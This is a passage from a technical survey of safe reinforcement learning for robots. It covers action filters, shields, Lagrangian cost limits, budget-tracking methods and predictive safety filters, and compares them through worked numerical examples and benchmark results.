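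Training a second policy on the filter's output can remove the dependence. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) argues that aliasing leads critics to overrate unsafe proposals, because the filter prevents their consequences. It therefore trains policies for several robots to imitate the executed safe actions, giving more weight to actions that turned out well or that the filter had corrected. Crediting corrected actions failed in the OptLayer experiments, but this method uses implicit Q-learning, an algorithm designed to learn from actions that another policy chose.

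Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learn with Imagination*, keep the filter during training but charge the policy for the harm that the filter prevented. Their method, S-3PO, uses a safety index ψ, which rises as a robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. At each step, a simulator f predicts the next state for both the proposed action â and the executed action a. The imaginary cost is the difference in danger:

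$$\Delta\psi_t=\psi\big(f(s_t,\hat a_t)\big)-\psi\big(f(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

If the proposal would have raised the index to 0.5 and the correction kept it at 0, the imaginary cost is 0.5. The policy receives this cost even though the robot stayed safe. A safe proposal has an imaginary cost of zero because the filter leaves it unchanged.

S-3PO requires the expected maximum of this cost over an episode to be zero, which replaces a separate limit for every step. Li and colleagues turn the maximum into a sum, which standard algorithms can handle, by counting only increases over the highest cost so far. For example, imaginary costs of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 contribute 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. S-3PO then updates the policy with constrained trust-region steps similar to those of CPO. For a set number of early updates, it accepts steps that lower the reward if they reduce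 the imaginary cost, so that the policy learns safety first.

The simulated robots, including a wheeled point, a three-link swimmer and a four-legged ant, had to reach goals without entering hazards or hitting pillars. With the filter on, S-3PO trained without any violations. After each round of training, Li and colleagues also ran the policy for 10,000 steps with the filter off. Its average cost was close to zero and lower than that of CPO, PCPO and a Lagrangian method, with similar reward. The filter intervened less as training went on, and eventually hardly at all. When plain TRPO was trained behind the same filter, interventions continued throughout. The comparison with CPO and the others is uneven, because S-3PO had a simulator to identify dangerous actions before they were taken, while the other methods had to learn from costs they incurred.

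In one task, the policy broke the limits more often when Li and colleagues replaced the imaginary cost with the size of the correction. The imaginary cost and the size of the correction can differ widely. In the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, the length of the correction is the predicted excess over the limit divided by the length of the sensitivity vector. If an action has a weak effect on the danger, even a slight excess needs a large correction, so penalising the size of the correction overstates the danger.

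S-3PO needs the simulator only during training, but Li and colleagues assume that the simulator is exact. Their proof that training is free of violations also assumes very short time steps and no more than one dangerous obstacle at a time. Without the filter, the policy's guarantee holds only in expectation, and the policy still committed occasional violations in the tests, although its cost was near zero. A danger missing from the simulator would neither trigger a correction nor add to the imaginary cost.

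## Limits on total cost, and the case for a single objective

With a limit on total cost, no action is safe or unsafe by itself, because whether the agent should take it depends on how much cost it has already incurred and on what else it could do within the limit. This is the strongest reason for training one policy on reward and cost together.

Suppose an agent may incur at most one unit of cost per episode. An early action incurs one unit and earns a reward of 2, and a later action incurs one unit and earns 10. A reward policy that ignores the limit selects both. A correction that acts only once the limit has been reached allows the first action and blocks the second, so the agent earns 2 instead of 10. Making the correction stricter does not help, because blocking only the early action would require comparing the two rewards, and in the usual design the correction step receives no information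 about reward.

A policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for cost can make this comparison. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the early action is worth 2 − λ and the later one 10 − λ, so the agent rejects the first and takes the second for any λ between 2 and 10.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian method finds such a price during training. It combines return and cost in one function:

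$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Training changes the policy to raise L. After each policy update, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ, which is the price of a unit of cost:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The weight on cost rises while the policy's total cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a rate set by η. SEditor trains its editor with the same kind of weight.

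In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain why this function represents the original problem. If a policy is within the limit, the Lagrange multiplier that minimises L is zero, which leaves the policy's return unchanged. If it is over the limit, L falls without bound as the multiplier rises. The policy with the highest minimum L is therefore the best policy within the limit.

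The algorithm works in the opposite order and looks for the non-negative multiplier at which the highest achievable L is lowest. For any such multiplier, the highest L is at least the best return within the limit, because a policy that stays within the limit has an L no lower than its return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of this highest L, over all multipliers, and the best return within the limit. When the gap is zero, the best policy within the limit is also a best policy for the single objective at some multiplier.

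The gap can be zero because an agent can choose between policies at random. If it tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, it gets the average of their expected costs and the average of their returns. By changing the odds, it can reach any point on the line between the two policies on a plot of return against expected cost. Each extra unit of budget therefore adds no more to the best return than the one before. The right price at a given budget is the slope of the curve of best return against budget, or the extra return per unit of extra budget. In the first example, the first unit of budget adds 10 to the return and a second would add 2. The curve bends at a budget of 1, so any price between 2 and 10 works at that budget.

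This argument assumes that reward and cost are both expected totals with finite values, that the agent can randomise freely, and that some policy stays strictly below the cost limit. The last condition keeps the required penalty weight on cost finite. A neural network may be unable to represent the required mixture of policies, which can leave a gap between the optimal values of the constrained problem and the single-objective problem.

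An agent must sometimes randomise to get the best return within a cost limit. Suppose it makes a single choice between an action worth 10 at a cost of 1 and an action worth 4 at no cost, and its expected cost must be at most 0.5. If it takes each action half the time, its expected cost is 0.5 and its expected return is 7. A filter that bans the first action because its cost exceeds 0.5 leaves the agent with a return of 4. The right Lagrange multiplier here is 6, because both actions are worth 4 after subtracting 6 times their cost. L is then 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7, which equals the best return, so the duality gap is zero. If the agent could not randomise, its best return within the limit would be 4, and the gap would be 3.

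Some problems also require a policy with memory. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that when reward and cost have different discount factors, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

### Late prices and oscillation

When the Lagrange multiplier is 6, the two actions are equally good, so the multiplier does not determine how often to take each. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, η is 1, and the agent always adopts the best policy for the current multiplier. For the first dozen updates, it always takes the costly action, which exceeds the limit by 0.5 and raises the multiplier by 0.5 each time. After that, the agent alternates between always taking the costly action and never taking it. Over many updates, the cost averages 0.5 and the return averages 7, which are the correct values, but none of the individual policies is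 correct and half of them exceed the limit.

Neural-network policies change gradually, so their swings are less extreme, but the cause is the same. The Lagrange multiplier changes only after the cost has changed, and the policy then takes time to adjust. A larger η shortens the initial run of violations but makes the later swings wider. In PPO-PID, a common remedy, the multiplier also depends on the size of the current violation and whether it is growing.

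*CSPO* raises the price temporarily whenever the policy is over its limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{J_c(\pi)-d}{\|g_c\|^2}\qquad\text{while } J_c(\pi)>d$$

Here g_c is the cost gradient and α is a number between 0 and 1. The smallest change in the weights that would bring the predicted cost back to the limit has length (J_c − d)/‖g_c‖. This change is the Euclidean projection that PCPO uses. CSPO's extra penalty adds a fraction α of it to the policy gradient, which builds the projection into a single objective.

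Suppose a policy is 5 over its limit and α is 0.3. If the cost gradient has length 10, the limit is 0.5 away and the extra weight on the cost is 0.015. If the gradient has length 1, the limit is 5 away and the extra weight is 1.5. A quadratic penalty with a fixed coefficient would push the policy ten times harder in the first case, where the limit is closer, and could easily overshoot. The extra weight is zero once the policy is within its limit, so it does not change which policies satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum.

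The experiments covered five speed-limit tasks and four navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. CSPO's final average cost was within the limit on all nine. The ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded it on four, though only slightly on two of them. In navigation, CSPO achieved the highest return of the methods that met the limit. On the HalfCheetah robot, however, FOCOPS reached a return of 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

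CSPO still needs tuning. The experiments used an α of 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation. It also depends on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to estimate when costs are rare. Because the extra penalty applies only after a violation, it shortens violations but does not prevent them.

### Charging before the limit

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the price rise before the average cost reaches the limit. They start from the observation that computing the best price exactly for the current policy would make the swings worse. The exact price is zero when the policy is under its limit and jumps to the highest allowed value as soon as the policy goes over. Their method, SDLA, sets the price to the solution of

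$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi)+m(\lambda)-d\big)$$

and keeps it between zero and a maximum. The term m(λ) is a second average of the cost over the same batch of episodes. It gives more weight to episodes that still have a high return after paying for their cost at price λ. If the most rewarding episodes are also the costliest, m is high and the price rises early. As the price rises, the costly episodes lose weight, so the equation has only one solution, which a simple numerical search finds.

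When every episode has the same cost, m equals that cost. The experiments use a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, so a cost of 20 gives a price of 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5, and a cost of 25 gives 2.5. The price is zero only when the cost is 12.5 or less, which is half the limit.

This reduced violations during training. On the Ant robot, the policy was over its limit in 6.7 per cent of updates, compared with 38.7 per cent for the ordinary Lagrangian method. On Walker2d, the figures were 13.0 and 41.7 per cent. The penalty weight changed about ten times as much from one update to the next as it did under the ordinary method, so the improvement did not come from a steadier weight. Penalising the policy before it reached the limit does not fully explain the improvement either. When Yu, Song and colleagues replaced the current average cost in the formula with a fixed threshold at half the limit, violations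 on Ant rose to 24.8 per cent.

They also tested SDLA on 18 settings of HASARD, a set of tasks in which agents act from camera images. It was the only method whose average cost met the budget in every setting, and its reward was the highest among methods that met the budget. But the results for the other methods came from archived runs.

SDLA's weakness is that its multiplier depends only on the latest batch. An ordinary multiplier keeps rising while the policy is over its limit, whereas SDLA's settles at the value that solves its equation. That value is correct only for a particular β, which itself depends on the correct multiplier. With a different β, the policy can end up over the limit or further below it than necessary. In the theoretical analysis, a larger β tightens the bound on violations and loosens the bound on lost reward. The proof of convergence covers policies stored as tables,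 not neural networks.

### A comparison of seven methods

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods for limiting cost with an ordinary PPO agent that ignored cost. They used eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty (24 settings) and ran each method ten times, for 500 million steps per run. The limit on the average cost per episode was again 25.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Settings within the limit | Highest return within the limit |
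|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | learned price | 96% | 2 settings |
| FOCOPS | limit built into each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | learned price with faster feedback | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | alternating reward and cost updates | 58% | 3 |
| PPOCost | fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté PPO | remaining budget in the state | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | none | 12% | 2 |

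No method did best throughout. The method with a learned penalty weight met the limit most reliably, and only it met the limit in every setting at the two harder levels, but its return was rarely the highest. P3O most often had the highest return among methods that met the limit, but it exceeded the limit in more than a quarter of the settings.

The rankings also depend on choices unrelated to safety. PPO has a clipping parameter that restricts how much each update can change the policy. On the block-pushing task, reducing this parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Many comparisons of safe reinforcement learning methods rely on three or five runs, but Tomilin and colleagues found that a 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the average score with three runs, and 22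 per cent with five.

The benchmark included no shields or action filters, so it is evidence for the Lagrangian method over closely related methods, but it doesn't show whether a correction step would do better.

### Carrying the budget in the state

In the first example, the reward policy wastes the budget because it doesn't know that there is one. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit d, and each step reduces it:

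$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty n at every step instead. In the example, an agent that uses its unit early has nothing left when the gain of 10 appears, so taking that gain would trigger the penalty. An agent that observes z can learn that saving the unit earns 10 and using it early earns 2.

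Sauté RL trains one policy on one reward, but its extra state variable, z, is also useful with a separate correction. Adding z turns a limit on the total cost of every run into a per-state limit, z ≥ 0. Oh and colleagues' theorem then applies, so a perfect filter that observes z need not reduce the best achievable return, provided the reward policy also observes z and trains with the filter in place.

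The guarantee is stronger than the Lagrangian one because it covers every run instead of the average. In Sootla and colleagues' double pendulum experiment, two methods that limit the average cost, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, met the limit on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and exceeding it from others. On a simpler pendulum task, none of the test runs with Sauté exceeded the limit, whether the underlying algorithm was SAC, PPO or TRPO.

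The guarantee requires an infinite penalty and a policy that is optimal for it, but in practice the penalty n is finite. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test runs that exceeded the limit, but values of 10,000 and more increased it again, probably for numerical reasons. A few runs also exceeded the limit in the more complex Safety Gym tasks. The method does nothing to prevent violations during training, when the agent is still learning how its actions affect the penalty.

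Results from other researchers vary widely. Besides the 25 per cent in CRAX, the tables of Yu, Song and colleagues show that the PPO version stayed within the limit on all five speed-limit tasks but in only 7 of the 18 HASARD settings. A method designed to satisfy the limit in every run should also satisfy it on average, so these failures suggest that the method learned poorly, not that it had a different aim.

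### A shield that corrects probabilities

Sauté gives up the gain from randomising because it holds every run to the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raise this objection to both Sauté and ordinary hard shields with a small example. In it, the expected cost must be at most 0.5, and one of the two starting actions can lead to a path whose cost is above 0.5. The best policy takes each action half the time, with an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected return of 0.5. A hard shield blocks the costly action, and Sauté penalises the path that follows it. The objection applies only if the limit is on expected cost, since both methods are right to rule the path out if every run must meet the limit.

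Their own shield, ProSh, corrects the probabilities of actions instead of individual actions. The agent attaches a cost budget to each action it might take. A critic estimates the lowest expected future cost that is achievable after each action, and the shield raises any budget below that estimate. It then calculates b, the average of these budgets under the agent's own probabilities. If b exceeds the current budget x, the shield mixes in the safest action with probability

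$$q=\frac{b-x}{b-b_{\text{safe}}}$$

where b_safe is the critic's estimate for the safest action. (The formula is slightly different with discounting.)

In the randomising example, suppose the agent always proposes the action worth 10. Its average budget b is 1, x is 0.5 and b_safe is 0, so q is 0.5. The shield therefore returns the even mixture that earns 7, without any information about reward. The shield can't decide whether the agent should save its budget for later, so the agent has to learn this. It can do so because it observes the remaining budget and trains with the shield in place.

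The guarantee is on expected cost and depends on the critic. If Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, the expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The constant varies between the paper's theorems. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of only 0.1, the extra term is between 10 and 20, while the limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. The bound is therefore of little practical use until the critic is very accurate everywhere. The proof that the shield preserves the best achievable return covers only deterministic environments.

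In the experiments, with three runs per task, ProSh did better than one would expect from this bound. It kept its cost under the limit throughout training on two speed-limit tasks, and after a few early steps on two circle-driving tasks. On two tasks with scattered hazards, its average cost was close to the limit, and it earned somewhat less reward than CPO and FOCOPS, which both exceeded the limit.

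### When chance uses up the budget

Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs can also fail when outcomes are random. Brahmanage and Kumar, in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), show why and propose a different update. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.6. An action has no immediate cost, but it leads with equal probability to a bad state, where a cost of 1 is unavoidable, or to a good state, where the agent can avoid all further cost. The expected cost is 0.5 if the agent does so, which is within the limit. With simple subtraction, the agent still has a budget of 0.6 in either state. It incurs a cost of 1 in the bad state regardless, and is allowed to incur 0.6 in the good state. Its expected total cost can then reach 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is over the limit.

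Their update sets the next budget δ′ to

$$\delta'=V_c^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Here Q_c* is the lowest expected future cost achievable after the action, and V_c* is the same quantity for the state that follows. The agent gets enough budget to cover the cost that is now unavoidable, plus whatever it had to spare before. Without discounting, the new budget is 1.1 in the bad state and 0.1 in the good one, which average 0.6 as required. An agent that lands in the bad state receives a larger budget, so a single run can cost far more than the limit. ProSh updates its budget in a similar way.

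The agent may take only actions whose Q_c* is within the current budget. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy following this rule meets the limit in expectation, if the cost values are exact and the limit is achievable. They acknowledge that the rule may be stricter than the original limit. In the randomising example, the rule bans the action worth 10 because its cost of 1 exceeds the budget of 0.5, so the agent earns 4 instead of 7.

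The algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded data, so training causes no new violations. It first learns the cost values, ignoring reward, and then learns a reward policy from the same data with a range of budgets added. On DSRL, a standard benchmark for learning safe policies from recorded data, its average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, and on 16 of them it had the highest reward of the safe methods. In small grid tasks with random movements, where the best policy is known, it earned only slightly less reward than that policy.

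The researchers also trained it on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In crowded test scenarios, ships came dangerously close to another vessel 26 per cent of the time under the learned policy and 30 per cent under the human captains. The policy reached its goal in 88 per cent of tests. Another method had close encounters 11 per cent of the time but never reached the goal. The other ships followed recorded routes and did not react to the learned policy, so real encounters might turn out differently.

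### Handing over to a cautious policy

A fallback policy can protect a total-cost limit too, if it takes over while there is still enough budget left for it to finish. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that already meets the limit, which an engineer might train in a simulator or from recorded data. A new policy then explores for more reward. At each step t, it may take its proposed action only if

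$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The sum is the cost so far. Q̄_c is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It is computed from a learned model of the system, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. If the total reaches the limit, the agent switches to the cautious policy.

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends when it hands over to the cautious policy. The last reward of that episode is a conservative estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. In the first example, an agent that used its cost budget early would have to hand over before it could collect the gain of 10, so the agent learns in the model to save its budget.

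Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in every training episode meets the limit on expected cost. This is the probability that the learned model's error estimates are correct, so it does not imply that each run is likely to stay within the limit. The theorem also requires the cautious policy to be safe in every version of the system that the model allows.

Brahmanage and Kumar's objection seems to apply to the handover rule, because the rule counts costs as they occur. In their example, with a limit of 0.6, the rule allows the first action, whose expected cost is 0.5. If the agent reaches the good state, it has incurred no cost and may take on a further expected cost of almost 0.6, so the expected total is again close to 0.8. The example has two discrete outcomes, whereas the theorem assumes smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, but it still suggests caution about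 the guarantee when outcomes depend heavily on chance.

The method stayed within the limit in all the reported experiments. In one, a real remote-controlled race car was trained to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car came to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In simulation, two common methods without a handover, CRPO and a Lagrangian method, started from the same cautious policies but didn't stay within the limit on every task.

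### Planning within a cost limit

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the separation to whole plans. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it, step by step, into a sequence of states and actions that resembles its training data. The researchers treat the cost limit as a restriction on which sequences the model may produce, and reward as a preference among those that remain. They therefore give the limit to the model as an input, and use the gradient of a learned reward predictor to adjust the sequence at each step:

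$$\text{direction}=(1+w)\,S(\tau,\ell)-w\,S(\tau)+k\,\nabla R(\tau)$$

S(τ, ℓ) is the model's suggested change to the sequence τ under the limit ℓ, and S(τ) is its suggestion without a limit. The weight w strengthens the effect of the limit, and k sets the strength of the reward adjustment.

The adjustment can still push a plan towards higher cost if high-reward sequences in the data are also costly. To counter this, Chen and colleagues train the reward predictor with a large penalty on sequences that incur a cost in their first few steps. The agent carries out only these steps before it plans again, so it can still avoid later costs. Their analysis shows that under certain conditions the penalty leads to lower cost than using the raw reward, but it does not guarantee that a plan meets the limit, either in expectation or in any single run.

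The planner kept the average cost within the limit on 36 of the same 38 benchmark tasks, and on 21 of them it had the highest reward of the safe methods. This result isn't directly comparable with Brahmanage and Kumar's 38 out of 38, because Chen and colleagues used a limit of 10 for every task, while the benchmark's usual limits range from 10 to 80. The trained model also adapted when they changed the limit from 1 to 3 to 10 within one episode. When they swapped the roles, using reward as the input and a cost gradient to adjust the plan, the planner broke the limit on every task they tried.

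## When the safety model is wrong or no safe action exists

Suppose a filter checks only whether the car from earlier would hit the wall within the next control step of 0.1 s. The car is moving at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop. At 8 m from the wall, the filter still allows coasting, because the car would travel only 1 m in the next step. After seven steps of coasting, the car is 1 m from the wall and only braking passes the check. One step of full braking leaves it 2.5 cm from the wall at 9.5 m/s, and no action passes. The car hits the wall more than twice as fast as if it had braked fully from 8 m. The filter would also have allowed coasting at 12 m, where the car could still have stopped.

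A longer look-ahead can fail in the same way. If the filter plans one second of full braking from 8 m away, it predicts that the car will travel 7.5 m and not reach the wall, so the plan passes. But at the end of that second, the car is still moving at 5 m/s with half a metre left.

### Recursive feasibility

Both filters lack recursive feasibility. A safety check has this property if, after any action that passes it, some action will also pass at the next step. One way to guarantee this is to check that the next state lies in an invariant set, meaning one the system can always stay inside, such as the car's safe set (x ≥ v²/10).

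A predictive filter can start from a much smaller invariant set. It plans several steps ahead, with a terminal condition that the plan must end in a set where a known controller can keep the system safe. For the car, that set could contain only the parked states. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) gives the standard proof that a valid plan at one step guarantees another at the next. Suppose the filter has found a plan that coasts for one step, brakes for 20 and ends with the car parked. After the first step, it can drop that step and add one at the end in which the car stays parked. The new plan is also valid, so a solution exists whatever the reward policy proposes next.

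Planning thus enlarges the small set. According to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), a state is safe if it can reach the terminal set within the planned steps without breaking a limit on the way. But the plan has to be long enough. If the car is moving at 10 m/s, no one-second plan can end with it parked, so the filter would reject every action even on an empty road.

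Engineers often have to learn the invariant set from data, and *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that a learned set is generally not invariant. Suppose the set is learned as if the car could brake at 5.5 m/s², when its limit is 5, so it contains every state with x ≥ v²/11. At 10 m/s, the car may then come within 9.09 m of the wall. One step of full braking leaves it 8.12 m away at 9.5 m/s, where the learned set requires 8.20 m. Since even full braking takes the car out of the set, the filter has no permitted action, and the car will hit the wall at about 3 m/s even if it keeps braking fully.

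### What a filter can do without a permitted action

A solver that finds no permitted action returns an error, so engineers must decide in advance what the machine should do. Many soften the limits with slack variables, as Sheebaelhamd and colleagues did, so the machine always receives an action. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control* warns that slack on the terminal condition gives up safety and recursive feasibility. The machine may leave the set defined by that condition and later break a limit, with no guarantee of returning to the set.

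*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage computes the smallest violations of the limits for which a plan exists. The second finds the action closest to the proposal, using plans that stay within those violations. If a plan without violations exists, the filter acts as if none were allowed. The paper then modifies the first stage to guarantee that the system returns to a state where the original problem has a solution, but this version no longer enforces the limits during the recovery.

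When no action meets its safety condition, FAITH instead moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, meaning the worst violation at any later time. Its training loss then reduces to the squared size of the correction plus λ times the predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues show that minimising this loss gives a predicted harm at most D²/λ above the lowest possible, where D is the greatest distance between any two actions. For one motor with commands between −1 and 1, D² is 4, so a λ of 100 allows an excess of up to 0.04. For 29 such motors, D² is 116 and the same λ allows up to 1.16, so a larger machine may need a much larger λ. In this case the filter no longer enforces the safety limit, and it reduces only the harm its critic predicts, which may differ from the real harm.

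The simulated humanoid learned to respond to a strong push by giving up its balance and falling away from the protected area, although its reward included no term for falling that way. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid but did not measure their performance there.

An emergency fallback can rescue the machine only from some states, so the filter in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) keeps its earlier plan in reserve. If the filter cannot solve the current problem, it discards the reward policy's proposal, follows the earlier plan, and then switches to a trusted terminal controller. The machine is guaranteed to stay within its limits only if disturbances stay within bounds that the designer set in advance.

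### Why reward-seeking makes model errors worse

Suppose an action a has a cost of 10a, the cost limit is 7, and larger actions earn more reward. Actions up to 0.7 are safe. If the filter's critic predicts every cost 0.5 too low, the filter permits actions up to 0.75. A policy that picked permitted actions at random would break the limit about 7 per cent of the time, but a policy that maximises reward would break it every time because it would always pick 0.75.

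Even an unbiased critic can let unsafe actions through. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 7.5 and a higher reward than any safe action. The critic's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each action has a 16 per cent chance of passing the filter, but the chance that at least one passes is 82 per cent, and the reward policy will learn to choose it.

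Training can also bias the cost critic toward underestimates. A policy trained to keep cost low favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the critic then learns from those low estimates when it evaluates earlier actions. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a Lagrangian version of SAC severely underestimated its costs and kept to its limit poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training, even when a safe optimal policy exists. According to *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), errors in the reward critic do less damage because that critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit. These three papers study methods that handle reward and cost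 in one policy, but a filter that relies on a learned cost critic is open to the same errors.

There is less direct evidence from filters. In the clearest case, described earlier, a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' flawed filter learned to cross the boundary. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a single failed episode in which an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart switched to its safety policy before the mistake but failed anyway. The paper attributes the failure to the goal-seeking policy heading for states that the safety policy rarely visited during training.

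### Wider margins and fewer permitted actions

The usual remedy is to add a margin to the predicted cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Don't Trade Off Safety* train several cost critics and use a cautious estimate that rises when the critics disagree. The table applies fixed margins to the example with ten unsafe actions. The last column is for a safe action with a true cost of 6.5.

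| Margin added to predicted cost | Chance that at least one unsafe action passes | Chance that the safe action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 16% |

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) measured this trade-off on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how each action will change them. Such a model can predict impossible outcomes when an action is unlike its training data. In a driving example, it predicted that a car entering an unfamiliar danger zone would jump to a safe place.

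To detect such cases, Seo and colleagues trained several networks to make the same prediction, and the filter treated strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. They tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
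| With a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder measure does not distinguish a lack of data from ordinary randomness. It prevented slightly more failures, but the arm left more than a quarter of its attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower. The filter that accounted for disagreement prevented more of these failures than the filter that ignored it.

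Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that links the margin to the risk. They learn a fallback policy and its expected future cost V. Every state with V at or below a threshold ξ̄ is within the limits. The safety condition on the next state s′ is

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta V(s')}\big]\le\xi,\qquad \xi<\bar\xi$$

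and the probability that V exceeds the threshold after the step is then at most

$$e^{-\beta(\bar\xi-\xi)}$$

A larger β gives bad outcomes more weight. If V will be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the left side of the condition is 0.16 for β = 1 and 0.77 for β = 10. Raising β or widening the gap between ξ and ξ̄ lowers the risk but rules out more actions. The risk adds up over time, as it does with a shield's risk threshold. If β times the gap is 7, the upper limit on the risk is 0.09 per cent per step and about 9 per cent over 100 steps. Lederer and colleagues assume that the designer knows how likely each possible version of the dynamics is, and they tested the method only in simulation.

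### Shields built from samples

A probabilistic shield needs the probability of each transition, which engineers often have to estimate. In the wet corridor from earlier, the robot slips with probability 0.1. If engineers test a move ten times, they have a 35 per cent chance of seeing no slips. Their best single estimate of the slip probability would then be zero, and a shield based on it would let the robot travel right beside the lava.

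*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals instead of single probability estimates. After ten trials without a slip, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slip probability is 0 to 31 per cent. After 100 slips in 1,000 trials, it is about 8 to 12 per cent. The shield uses the worst-case probabilities within the intervals and tracks how much of the permitted violation probability remains, much as ProSh tracks a cost budget.

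If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield provably keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. The 95 per cent confidence must apply to all the intervals at once, so each one has to be wider than in the example. Trials also cannot prove that an event never happens, so the designer must know either which transitions are possible or the lowest probability that any possible transition can have.

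Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on six small tasks, using 10 to 20,000 simulated samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level, and their reward rose with the number of samples. Shields based on single estimates often earned high reward but frequently missed the required level with small and moderate samples. This is consistent with the reward policy exploiting errors in the shield, although the experiments did not test that explanation. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the required level.

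Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a limit such as the 5 per cent risk allowed in the ordinary version of *Pacman*, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements. The method also needs a lot of data. The *Pacman* model has 4,624 states even without the coins, so sampling every action 20,000 times in every state would take hundreds of millions of simulated steps.

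### Enforcing safety when recorded data run out

In offline-to-online learning, a policy first learns from recorded data and then continues to learn by acting. When it starts acting, it tries actions that the recordings do not cover, so its critics may be badly wrong about them. In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (ACL 2026), Cai, Zhang and Wang let the reward policy explore freely, then project its actions onto a safe set. Like Gros and colleagues, they also train the critic to consider only safe next actions.

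The safe set does not come from data, although the paper's title calls the enforcement data-driven. In *Guardian*, an earlier version of the work, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the set by a fixed rule that labels each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. They prove that learning converges under this rule, but not that the rule is correct or that it always leaves a permitted action.

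In their test on the Atari game *Seaquest*, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative, a shield that uses a learned classifier. A correct rule that always left a permitted action would have prevented violations altogether. When the critic was not restricted to safe actions, the score in the game *Qbert* fell from 17,464 to 13,478, slightly below the 13,867 that the agent scored without any safety component.

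### When the world changes after deployment

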